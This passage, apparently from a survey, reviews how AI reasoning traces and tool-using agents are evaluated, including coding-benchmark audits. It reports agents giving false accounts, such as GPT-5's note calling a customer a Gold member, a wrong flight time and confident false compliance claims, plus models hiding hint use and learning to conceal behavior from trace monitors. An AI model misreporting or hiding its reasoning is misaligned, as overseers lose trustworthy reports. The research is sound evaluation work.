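On GSM8K, the researchers changed numbers or arithmetic operations, while on the other tests they inserted false statements. To separate the effect of the type of error from that of difficulty, they also inserted false statements into GSM8K solutions, which led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time. Changing numbers in BIG-Bench Hard's multistep arithmetic problems did so 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore matters even when the type of error stays the same. The type of error matters too, because false statements had much less effect than changed numbers on those arithmetic problems.

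A model that answers correctly after an error is planted in its written reasoning may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have read it and fixed the mistake. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning resisted planted errors better than Gemma did. Thinking models often check their own work, so this test can underestimate how much they use their written reasoning.

### Whether the text shows which steps mattered

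*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the importance of individual steps without planting errors. The model finished a solution many times from just before a step and many times from just after it. The step's importance is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer.

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect on the chance of reaching the original answer, but the second led the model to a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%, even though the two remarks look equally important.

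Language models that read the traces were poor at identifying the important steps. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Training a model specifically for the task helped a lot on solutions with wrong answers but much less on those with correct ones. A step grader may therefore be right that a step is valid but still be poor at detecting whether it contributed to the answer.

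Du and colleagues also found that turning on thinking in a small Qwen model raised the share of responses already likely to end correctly at the first step from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before the response began. The result doesn't establish this, because each repeated attempt still included a written solution, and a model that reliably worked out the answer in writing would produce the same result.

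### When a model needs the trace to solve the task

METR argued that earlier studies had made faithfulness look worse than it is by using hints that a model could understand without writing anything. It therefore created 131 clues, many of which required work to decode. In one, the model has to solve a brainteaser in an email, which gives 11, and then add 4, as instructed in a reply, to reach the target answer of 15. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

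The researchers examined 21,272 runs with clues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3 235B could not decode without a reasoning trace. They found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of decoding it.

This standard is lenient. Suppose the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then wonders what 16 plus 7 is. The trace passes because it contains the arithmetic, even though the dream is made up. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they often failed to, even when the clue was hard. The experiment therefore shows that models write down calculations they can't do without writing them down, but not that they honestly report where those calculations came from.

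Such traces can still reveal cheating. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the trace but not the clue, and asked whether the model that wrote the trace had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the solutions that relied on a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine ones. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, also describes monitoring traces as effective for detecting misbehavior in current models. But if only 1% of the solutions on a benchmark relied on a leaked answer, about four out of five flags would be false at METR's error rates, so people would need to check them.

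METR's setup was also unnatural. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR firmly told the models to use them. This instruction may have led the models to mention the clues more often.

Lanham and colleagues, Jia and Mu, and METR all find that models depend more on their reasoning traces when a task is hard for them. The traces models produce on a benchmark may therefore become less informative as models improve, because problems that once required written reasoning become easy enough to solve without it.

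### The case against reading traces as thought

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) reject the idea that traces reveal a model's thinking. They point out that training typically rewards correct final answers and does not directly require the text before them to be valid. A model that writes "aha" may be imitating the way people write.

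Kambhampati and colleagues draw their main evidence from mazes, where a program can check every line of a trace. In one setup, described in *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the model receives the start, goal and walls of a 30-by-30 grid. It learns from 50,000 examples to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm and then give the path. They report that in experiments of this kind, whether a trace was valid was only loosely related to whether the path was correct. They also trained models on traces swapped between mazes, so the steps were unrelated to the maze being solved. These models found correct paths about as well as models trained on the right traces, and accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed swapped and right traces.

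This shows that a model can benefit from writing text that would be nonsense as an explanation. But these models were trained for a narrow task, and the result doesn't establish that large thinking models also ignore the content of their traces. The corruption experiments suggest that content matters on hard problems. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a trace may sometimes be interpretable, but argue that users can't rely on it.

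Kambhampati and colleagues also cite an experiment that supports their concern about trust. People who couldn't check an answer themselves became more likely to accept wrong answers when they saw the reasoning trace or a summary of it. The researchers therefore recommend verifying the solution itself, which is also an argument for outcome grading.

### Valid arguments and faithful accounts

None of this is a problem for a proof, which can be valid even if the model recalled the result first and found the argument later. The same applies to a worked solution for a student, who needs correct steps rather than a history of the model's computation.

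Claims about the model need more evidence. A sound solution to the quadratic shows that the model can produce a valid argument for that equation, which is worth measuring, but it doesn't show that the model would have found the answer without having seen it before. Changing the numbers or reversing the question would test this better than reading the trace more closely.

A flawed trace is also limited evidence about the inner process. Arcuschin and colleagues consider traces more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones. But Gemma still reached the right answer after about 96% of the planted errors on GSM8K, so the answer need not depend on an error in the text. Guo and colleagues found unsound working for half of the correct olympiad answers, which shows that the models wrote bad arguments but doesn't establish that they guessed.

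Outside evaluators often can't see the full trace. Kambhampati and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the raw traces of their leading models. A grader who reads only the visible answer will miss most of what the trace could reveal about a hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of an open-weight model. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the trace but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Some omissions are natural in a short reply. Rewarding good-looking traces in training can also make them less informative, because a model may learn to stop mentioning unwanted behavior while continuing it.

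## Audits of agents that use tools

An agent's log is more dependable evidence than a reasoning trace. The software that runs the tools records every call and result, regardless of what the model writes about them. Evaluators can use this record to check what the agent looked up, what it changed and whether its statements to the user were true, but most benchmarks score only the end result.

### A refund graded by its final state

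In a typical customer-service test, the agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and another language model plays the customer. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind, with retail and airline tasks. When the conversation ends, the grader computes the score from the final database and the agent's messages to the customer. The tools enforce some policy rules, for example by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply others itself, such as the free baggage allowance, which determines how many bags the customer must pay for. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and each is meant to have a single correct outcome under the policy.

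Suppose a customer tells an online shop that it charged her twice and asks for a refund. Under the shop's policy, the agent must verify her identity, confirm that the second charge (C2) duplicates the first (C1) and is eligible for a refund, and then refund the exact amount. The reference answer is a database with one new refund of $49.99 for C2.

One agent follows every rule. Another never verifies the customer's identity and looks up only one of the two charges, C1, but issues the correct refund because both charges are for the same amount. A third makes all the required checks and then promises that the money will arrive within two days, although neither the tools nor the policy gave a delivery time. All three leave the database in the same state, so a grader that compares only final states passes them all.

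Tool use is faithful when what the tools returned supports the agent's actions and claims. The refund based on C1 is unfaithful because a price read from one charge is not evidence about another, even when the two prices match. The two-day promise is also unfaithful, although that agent's refund was supported. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar refund as its main example. It notes that the log shows which evidence was available before an action, but not whether the model internally relied on it. Faithful tool use is therefore easier to verify than faithful reasoning, but it is a weaker property.

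Final-state grading catches mistakes that a reader of the conversation would miss. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 78% of the observed failures, the agent left the database in the wrong state even though the conversation looked like a success.

### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas, in *Beyond Task Completion* (March 2026), call a run a corrupt success if the agent reaches the correct final state but violates the required procedure on the way. Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, describes each run on four axes:

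- **Utility** is whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own criterion.
- **Efficiency** covers turns, time, tokens and tool calls, and whether any calls were redundant.
- **Interaction quality** includes whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered her questions.
- **Procedural integrity** is whether the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done and reported the tools' data accurately.

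Under a gating rule, a run then counts as a success only if it passes the benchmark and all six yes-or-no checks: the four parts of procedural integrity, respecting the customer's wishes, and answering the customer's questions. Efficiency does not affect whether a run passes the gate.

Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, with four attempts at each task and GPT-5 as the judge. The last column follows from the two success rates:

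| Model | Tasks | Original success | Success after gating | Successes struck out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral beat Kimi before gating and fell behind it afterwards. The share of retail tasks that GPT-5 passed in all four attempts dropped from 58% to 24%.

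In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed a regular membership, but transferred her to a human colleague with a note that called her a Gold member. It got full marks because it had made the required lookup and changed nothing in the database. A colleague who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to. In another run, Kimi rebooked a passenger on the correct flights but told him one left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 11 p.m.

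Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes the judge had flagged and confirmed about 94 to 95% of the flags for each model. Removing the false alarms would therefore barely change the airline figures. But they didn't report a similar review of the successes the judge had accepted, so the number of missed violations is unknown. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, which could have worked in its favor. They attribute four of Mistral's apparent broken promises to the simulator rather than the agent but don't list those runs as false alarms, perhaps because the runs contained other violations.

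The size of the effect also depends on how strict the gate is. In one of Kimi's flagged runs, the agent said that a basic economy ticket can't be modified but didn't mention that the passenger could upgrade the cabin. The gate counts that omission the same as canceling a ticket against policy. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. The shares in the table are best read as the proportion of successes with *any* detected fault, from incomplete advice to unauthorized changes.

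*PolicyGuide* (2026) uses a narrower measure. It counts near misses, which are database changes in passing runs that the agent made without first looking up information the policy required. For a standard agent, 25.4% of the changes on airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks lacked at least one required lookup. These are shares of changes rather than runs, so they aren't directly comparable with the corrupt success rates. Asking the agent whether it followed the rules wouldn't help much. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of agents that must obey a long handbook, reports that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently claiming it had complied.

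### TRACE and its evidence bank

*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which grades an agent's path without a reference path. At each step, the agent writes a thought, chooses a tool, enters the inputs and receives a result. TRACE adds the tool, inputs and result to an evidence bank as one entry. A language model then compares the agent's thoughts with the bank.

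Here is how this might work for an invented version of the refund, in which the agent only has to decide whether C2 qualifies:

| Step | Agent's thought | Result added to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to see the recent charges | C1 and C2 are both for $49.99 |
| 2 | They may be for the same order | Both charges belong to order 881 |
| 3 | She is a premium member, so I should check her rewards | Rewards balance is zero |
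| 4 | I need to know whether C2 can be refunded | C2 is eligible |
| 5 | C2 is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund | None (final answer) |

The evaluator detects unsupported claims by comparing each thought with the evidence collected before that step. The thought at step 3 counts as a hallucination because no earlier result shows that the customer is a premium member. One of the five steps is unsupported, so the hallucination rate is 20%.

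TRACE measures efficiency only after the agent has reached a correct answer. The evaluator selects the smallest set of entries in the evidence bank from which the answer follows, then divides its size by the total number of entries. For example, if the bank has four entries and only the rewards balance is unnecessary, the efficiency is 3/4, or 75%. The order of the lookups doesn't affect this score. A third score, adaptivity, measures whether the agent tries a sensible alternative when a tool fails.

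To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues inserted unnecessary steps, unsupported thoughts and tool failures into clean tool-use records. With GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, accuracy at identifying unnecessary steps was 94.2% with the evidence bank and 81.5% when the model read the whole record. For unsupported thoughts, the bank raised accuracy only from 94.4% to 95.4%. On a second dataset, which tested only efficiency, it slightly lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4. Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than those that agents produce themselves.

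The researchers also graded sets of records in which agents solved the same task efficiently but made the tool calls in different orders. An ideal grader would give all of them 100. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator, TRACE averaged 98.7, against 77.3 for PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the previous state. TRACE therefore handles reordering well, but the experiment didn't include routes that use different tools.

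An agent that makes ten calls and needs all ten results scores 100% on efficiency, even if another tool could have answered the question in one call. TRACE also counts correct facts from the model's own memory as hallucinations, because it is meant to test whether the agent uses its tools. Scores also depend on the evaluator. On a scale where 1 means no unsupported thoughts, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.68 when Claude Sonnet 4 graded it and 0.95 when Llama-3.3-70B did.

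### What a grader misses if it reads only the replies

In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) measured how much a score rises when a grader looks only at what the agent tells the customer. Their benchmark, from the software company Salesforce, has 555 tasks in nine business areas, including retail, travel and payments. Each task has a list of checks, which may cover required actions, their inputs and order, the content of the replies, the final state and anything the agent must not do. The agent passes only if it satisfies every check.

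For the four systems in this comparison, grading the replies alone gave scores 10.5 to 11.0 points higher than the full set of checks. Most of the difference comes from the check on required actions, which reduced the number of tasks passed by 45 to 50 out of 555, or 8 to 9 points. Part of the gap arises because only 402 tasks have a requirement for the replies, and the other 153 seem to pass automatically at that stage. The result therefore shows how much higher scores on this benchmark would be without its other checks, rather than how often agents make false claims.

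Checking the actions isn't always enough either. In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was acceptable and it made the required calls in the right order, so it passed those checks. It failed the check on the final state because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

### When experts checked four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) reports how often the official graders of four tool-use benchmarks disagreed with people. Three experts read the full records of 496 tasks and settled their own disagreements by discussion. The work took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. The agent was Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three benchmarks.

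| Benchmark | Official grader | Tasks | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of function calls and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-bench, retail | Final database and checks on messages | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
| All | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

The benchmark with the fewest disagreements grades by fixed rules and the one with the most uses an LLM judge, but of the two in between, the one with an LLM judge has fewer disagreements. Because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and agents, the audit can't show which kind of grader is better in general.

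Eight of the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench were false negatives and three were false positives. Correcting them would raise the agent's score by five tasks, or about 4.5 points. In one false negative, which the paper lists under retail, a customer canceled two flight reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent took all five expected actions, left the database correct, and correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306. But the grader checked for the text "1628", a total that included reservations she had asked to cancel.

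In one of the false positives, a customer asked to return two orders and the agent transferred her to a human without processing the returns. The agent passed because the database had not changed and the reference answer didn't require a change. If the returns were valid, the reference answer was also wrong, and correcting it would have fixed the false positive without grading the agent's steps.

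Vaghasiya and colleagues found three false positives in 112 tasks, while Cao and colleagues struck out 56% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's retail successes. Differences in both the models and the standards may explain the gap. Vaghasiya and colleagues asked their experts whether the agent had achieved the customer's goal, while Cao and colleagues also required that it break no rules and make no false statements. An agent that refunds the right charge without verifying the customer's identity could therefore meet the first standard but not the second.

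For the audit, Vaghasiya and colleagues also tested whether scores are repeatable by running LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent, tasks and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 of the 95 tasks. The average was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The scores varied at least as much as they would if each task independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, which would give a standard deviation of about 4.7 points.

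The judge is one likely source of this variation. For each run, a language model writes a new list of key points for every task, and the judge uses that list to grade the agent. The same work could therefore pass against one list and fail against another. But the agent also redid every task in each of the 23 runs, so its behavior varied too. Grading the same saved records repeatedly would isolate the judge's share. On CRM-Agent-Bench, where programs do most of the checking, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 480 tasks in each of two rounds, yet 30 tasks had different outcomes between rounds.

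### Trajectory lock-in

Vaghasiya and colleagues list trajectory lock-in, where a check on the agent's path rejects a valid alternative, among the faults of benchmarks with fixed rules. They don't report how many of the 92 disagreements it caused.

In the refund task, the reference path might be to look up C1, then C2, then C2's eligibility. An agent could instead call a tool that lists all recent charges and get the same facts about C1 and C2 at once. It could also check eligibility first, since comparing the charges would be pointless if C2 couldn't be refunded. A grader that requires the reference calls in the reference order would fail both approaches. Kim and colleagues found that a recent tool-use benchmark, GTA, gives only one reference path for each request even though other valid paths exist. Listing them all would be impractical.

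A reference database can cause a similar problem by allowing only one final state. In one of the τ-bench runs that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change a basic economy ticket. GPT-5 correctly refused both requests and offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but the reference answer assumed that the agent would only refuse, so any new booking would have scored zero. The agent got full marks only because the simulated customer confirmed and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the booking. Hidden tests for coding agents can also be too narrow.

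### Comparing the remedies

Several kinds of check can replace or supplement a fixed path:

| Check | Faults it can catch | Faults it can miss | Valid routes it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence of calls | Skipped or extra calls | False statements to the user | One |
| Required milestones | Skipped checks, missing actions | Harmful extra actions | Several, if a milestone is a fact to establish rather than a particular call |
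| Forbidden actions | Prohibited calls | Incomplete work | Any that avoid the prohibited calls |
| State checks | Wrong, missing or duplicated changes | Skipped checks, false statements | Any that lead to an accepted state |
| Judge for what state checks can't cover | Poor or misleading replies | Faults outside the evidence it sees | Several, if its criteria don't prescribe a path |

Lin and colleagues use milestones based on facts, without an LLM judge. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases, of which 570 require the agent to use tools. A program keeps a ledger of each fact the agent has established, the record it concerns and the source it came from. The agent may gather evidence by different routes and perform independent actions in any order, but it must have all the required evidence before it acts.

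Lin and colleagues tested five models, each in two harnesses. On tasks with a single action, the agents made between 37.0% and 66.9% of their attempts to act before the evidence was complete. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, the combination with the highest overall score, did so in 38.8% of its attempts. Once the evidence was complete, nine of the ten combinations acted correctly at least 93% of the time. The ledger of required evidence might be too demanding if agents could justify an action with evidence it didn't list. To examine how much agents depend on the evidence, the researchers made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, and three of the combinations still acted about half the time.

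Milestones that name particular calls can bring back lock-in. In CRM-Agent-Bench, 529 of the 555 tasks require specific actions, though the ordering rules usually let an agent make unrelated calls in between. Wrong or missing actions were the most common failure for all sixteen systems, and Banerjee and colleagues describe validation by people and domain experts as ongoing. It isn't yet clear how many of those failures were valid alternatives. Even a reasonable milestone can cause errors if it is applied too literally. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker that blocked a change after the customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the reply wasn't simply "yes". The agent passed that task in one of four attempts with the checker and in all four without it.

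Checks for forbidden actions let an agent choose its own route, but an agent can pass them by doing nothing. On the 165 CRM-Agent-Bench tasks with at least one prohibition, agents respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but passed the full set of checks in only 66.8%. Prohibitions on single actions can also fail to enforce a limit on the whole process. An agent authorized to refund up to $100 in total could issue three refunds of $80, each of which would be allowed separately. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) argues that limits of this kind apply to the complete record, so a workflow can pass the check on every step and still break the policy.

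State checks allow different paths to the same result, and can allow different results if they examine only the relevant records. For the customer with the family emergency, such a check would verify that her original ticket was unchanged and ignore the new booking. Comparing the whole database is stricter and would also catch an unrelated change that nobody had thought to prohibit.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which combines state checks with a restricted judge. Programs first check whether the agent made the required changes. A judge then assesses other aspects, such as the quality of the replies, but cannot override a failed state check. In 420 runs by six models, the benchmark's verdict matched the experts' in 401 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it rejected acceptable work. The researchers have an interest in this result because the benchmark is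 their own, and they acknowledge that the tasks and models differ from those in their audit of the other benchmarks.

The errors also led the benchmark to rank three models that the experts had scored equally. The experts passed GLM-5, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4o-mini on 64 of 70 tasks each, while Tool-Veritas passed them on 62, 61 and 58.

Restricting a judge's evidence can also cause it to miss errors. The judge in CRM-Agent-Bench receives only the customer's request, the grading criteria and the agent's replies. This prevents it from overruling the record of what the agent did, but also from checking replies against the tools' data. It would miss the wrong departure time that Kimi gave unless the task's criteria included the correct one. The judge that Cao and colleagues used could catch that error because it had the whole record.

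Some failed or unproductive steps are a normal part of finding a solution. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) check whether each tool call could run, without comparing it with a reference path. In one setup, GPT-5.4 followed a plan that had not been checked in advance. It succeeded on 94% of the tasks, but only 47% of its runs had no invalid calls. An invalid call may do no harm if the tool rejects it and the agent then corrects it, but a valid call that refunds the wrong charge would do harm.

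Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had human annotators label each step in *AgentProcessBench* as correct, wrong or neutral. A neutral step is reasonable but makes little progress, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. A score based on the number of actions would count such a step against the agent. Across 8,509 steps, the annotators agreed 89.1% of the time, but language models often confused neutral steps with wrong ones.

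Between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, depending on the benchmark. On τ²-bench, 8.0% of steps were wrong and successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, or about one wrong step per run. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as successful only if every step was valid. That rule could reject a large share of these runs, including some in which the agent noticed and corrected its own mistake.

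## Audits of coding tests that reject working solutions

A test suite checks only a coding agent's finished program, so the agent can choose how to write it. But tests can reject working programs if their author had one particular solution in mind. In 2026, OpenAI audited two of the most widely used coding benchmarks and found this fault in both.

### How an old repair becomes a benchmark task

The tasks in the original SWE-bench, from 2023, come from past fixes to 12 public Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems. Each task combines a problem report, called an issue, with the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a proposed code change that the people who run a project, its maintainers, can merge or reject. The model gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own change, or patch, without seeing the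 tests.

The hidden tests come from the same pull request and check both the repair and the rest of the program. This makes tasks easy to produce and ties them to real problems. However, developers usually write such tests to check their own change. They know what they called their new functions and have no reason to allow for someone else's version.

Some of the resulting tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers help review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives the example of a user reporting that a function in the scikit-learn library ignores its "copy" setting. A programmer could make the setting work or remove it, and a test written for one choice could fail the other.

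### Two correct fixes that fail

Pylint checks Python code, and its companion tool pyreverse draws diagrams of it. In the task pylint-4551, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a variable *a* marked as text, the user wants the diagram to show something like "a : String". The developer who fixed this wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import it by name.

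The issue never mentions the function name that the tests import. If a model puts the same logic in a function with a different name, the import fails before any test in the file runs, and the model fails the task even if its diagrams are correct.

The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function nthroot_mod is meant to find numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user points out that the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, if a = 17², n = 5 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and 17² leave no remainder.

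The developer's pull request fixed this and two other reported problems, and it extended the function to divisors that aren't prime. The hidden tests cover all three problems, but the task describes only one. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI calls the Pylint tests narrow because they require one way of writing the fix, and the SymPy tests wide because they check behavior that wasn't requested in the task description. Adding the function's name to the task description would repair pylint-4551. To repair sympy-18199, the benchmark's maintainers would have to describe the other two problems or delete the tests for them.

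### Flaws in 16% of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit published in February. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem the engineers reported.

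The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The counts in this table follow from OpenAI's percentages:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

The 59.4% figure covers tasks that a strong model often failed. Unfair tests cause failures, so they are bound to be more common in this group than in the whole benchmark. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) overlook this in *SWE-Cycle* when they write that nearly 60% of the benchmark's tests are flawed. The audit establishes flaws in about 16% of the benchmark, which is still more than the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

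The other 362 tasks may have faults too. o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept at least one kind of solution, but the tests could still reject an unusual correct one or accept a wrong one.

A model that passed every task except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. But some models passed tasks that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, worth 6.2 points. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning trace included the parameter's name and a guess that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django added it in 4.1.

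The model had evidently learned this from material about Django in its training data. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce details of reference patches or task descriptions. A narrow test therefore rejects a model that works out its own solution but accepts one that has memorized the original, and such unequal error rates can reverse a ranking.

### The recommended replacement

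OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks also come from past code changes, but they are longer and cover more programming languages. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July, OpenAI withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. It found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all public tasks). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and found 249 broken ones (34.1%).

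These percentages use all 731 tasks as the denominator, so they don't have the selection problem that affects the 59.4% figure. But they could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that passed the filter.

"Broken" also covers both tests that can reject correct work and tests that can accept incorrect work. OpenAI lists four kinds of fault: tests that require unstated implementation details, prompts that omit requirements the tests enforce, prompts that mislead, and tests that check too little. Tests that check too little were the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The main fault in the other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, could cause correct work to fail.

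A score of 80.3% on the benchmark corresponds to about 587 passes. Even a model that passed every sound task would need at least 56 of those passes to come from broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but this is the main fault in only 69 of them. If the engineers' count is right, the best models must also have passed tasks with unfair requirements. A model can do this by guessing the missing detail, following the project's conventions or remembering the original code. OpenAI found signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro too, though they were much rarer than on SWE-bench Verified.

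### Tests that accept bad code

An independent auditor had warned against SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it. The auditor checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help and reported that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, from the forum software NodeBB, the model must let people register with an invitation token and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so they never check the new feature.

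The same audit found a test that requires a wrong answer. A bug in the software flipt made its "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list (5, 3.14159, 4), so the operator should return true. But the benchmark's copy of the test dates from before the developers fixed the bug, and it requires false.

OpenAI's reviewers chose lenient tests as the main fault in only about 28% of the tasks they judged broken. The two audits may differ because OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are good for finding tests that reject correct work but reveal little about wrong work that passed.

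Lenient tests also affect the older SWE-bench family. In one task from the plotting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in x and y. The original test removes values from both at once. One model's patch passed this test but crashed when only x had missing values.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had accepted failed other tests written by the projects' developers, and 29.6% behaved differently from the reference patch. The 7.8% is better evidence of mistakes, because different behavior may be acceptable when the issue leaves the programmer a choice.

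Evaluators can ask a project's maintainers whether they would accept patches that pass the tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites experiments by METR, which found that models with high benchmark scores often write patches that maintainers wouldn't accept. METR recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the hidden tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

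The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR took this as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary and divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so an approval rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The share of tasks counted as solved was on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers decided than when the tests did, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

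Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so they are false positives by any standard. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so passing them was an error only if a pass is supposed to mean that the code is ready to merge. The agents also had no chance to respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

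METR also looked for false negatives. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, from 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This result and OpenAI's finding of faults in most of the tasks that o3 often failed can both hold, because OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct patch, while METR checked whether the tests had actually done so. A patch that fails a flawed task's tests may still be wrong for an ordinary reason. METR's sample is also small enough that the true share of tasks with a wrongly rejected patch could be as high as 19%.

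Guan and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by grading agents with conventional test scripts and with a language model that could also read and run the code. People then reviewed 371 cases where the two disagreed and sided with the model in 98.6% of them. Of the script failures, 36.0% came from excessive strictness, 27.0% from excessive leniency and 32.8% from scripts that broke down. These figures don't show how often scripts are wrong overall, because the sample contains only disagreements. Only 93 of the cases involved fixing code, and the rest involved setting up software or writing tests.

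### Datacurve's 24% and 8.5%

In May 2026, the startup Datacurve released a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, along with an audit of SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on each task. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve's own page lists 25% and 8%.

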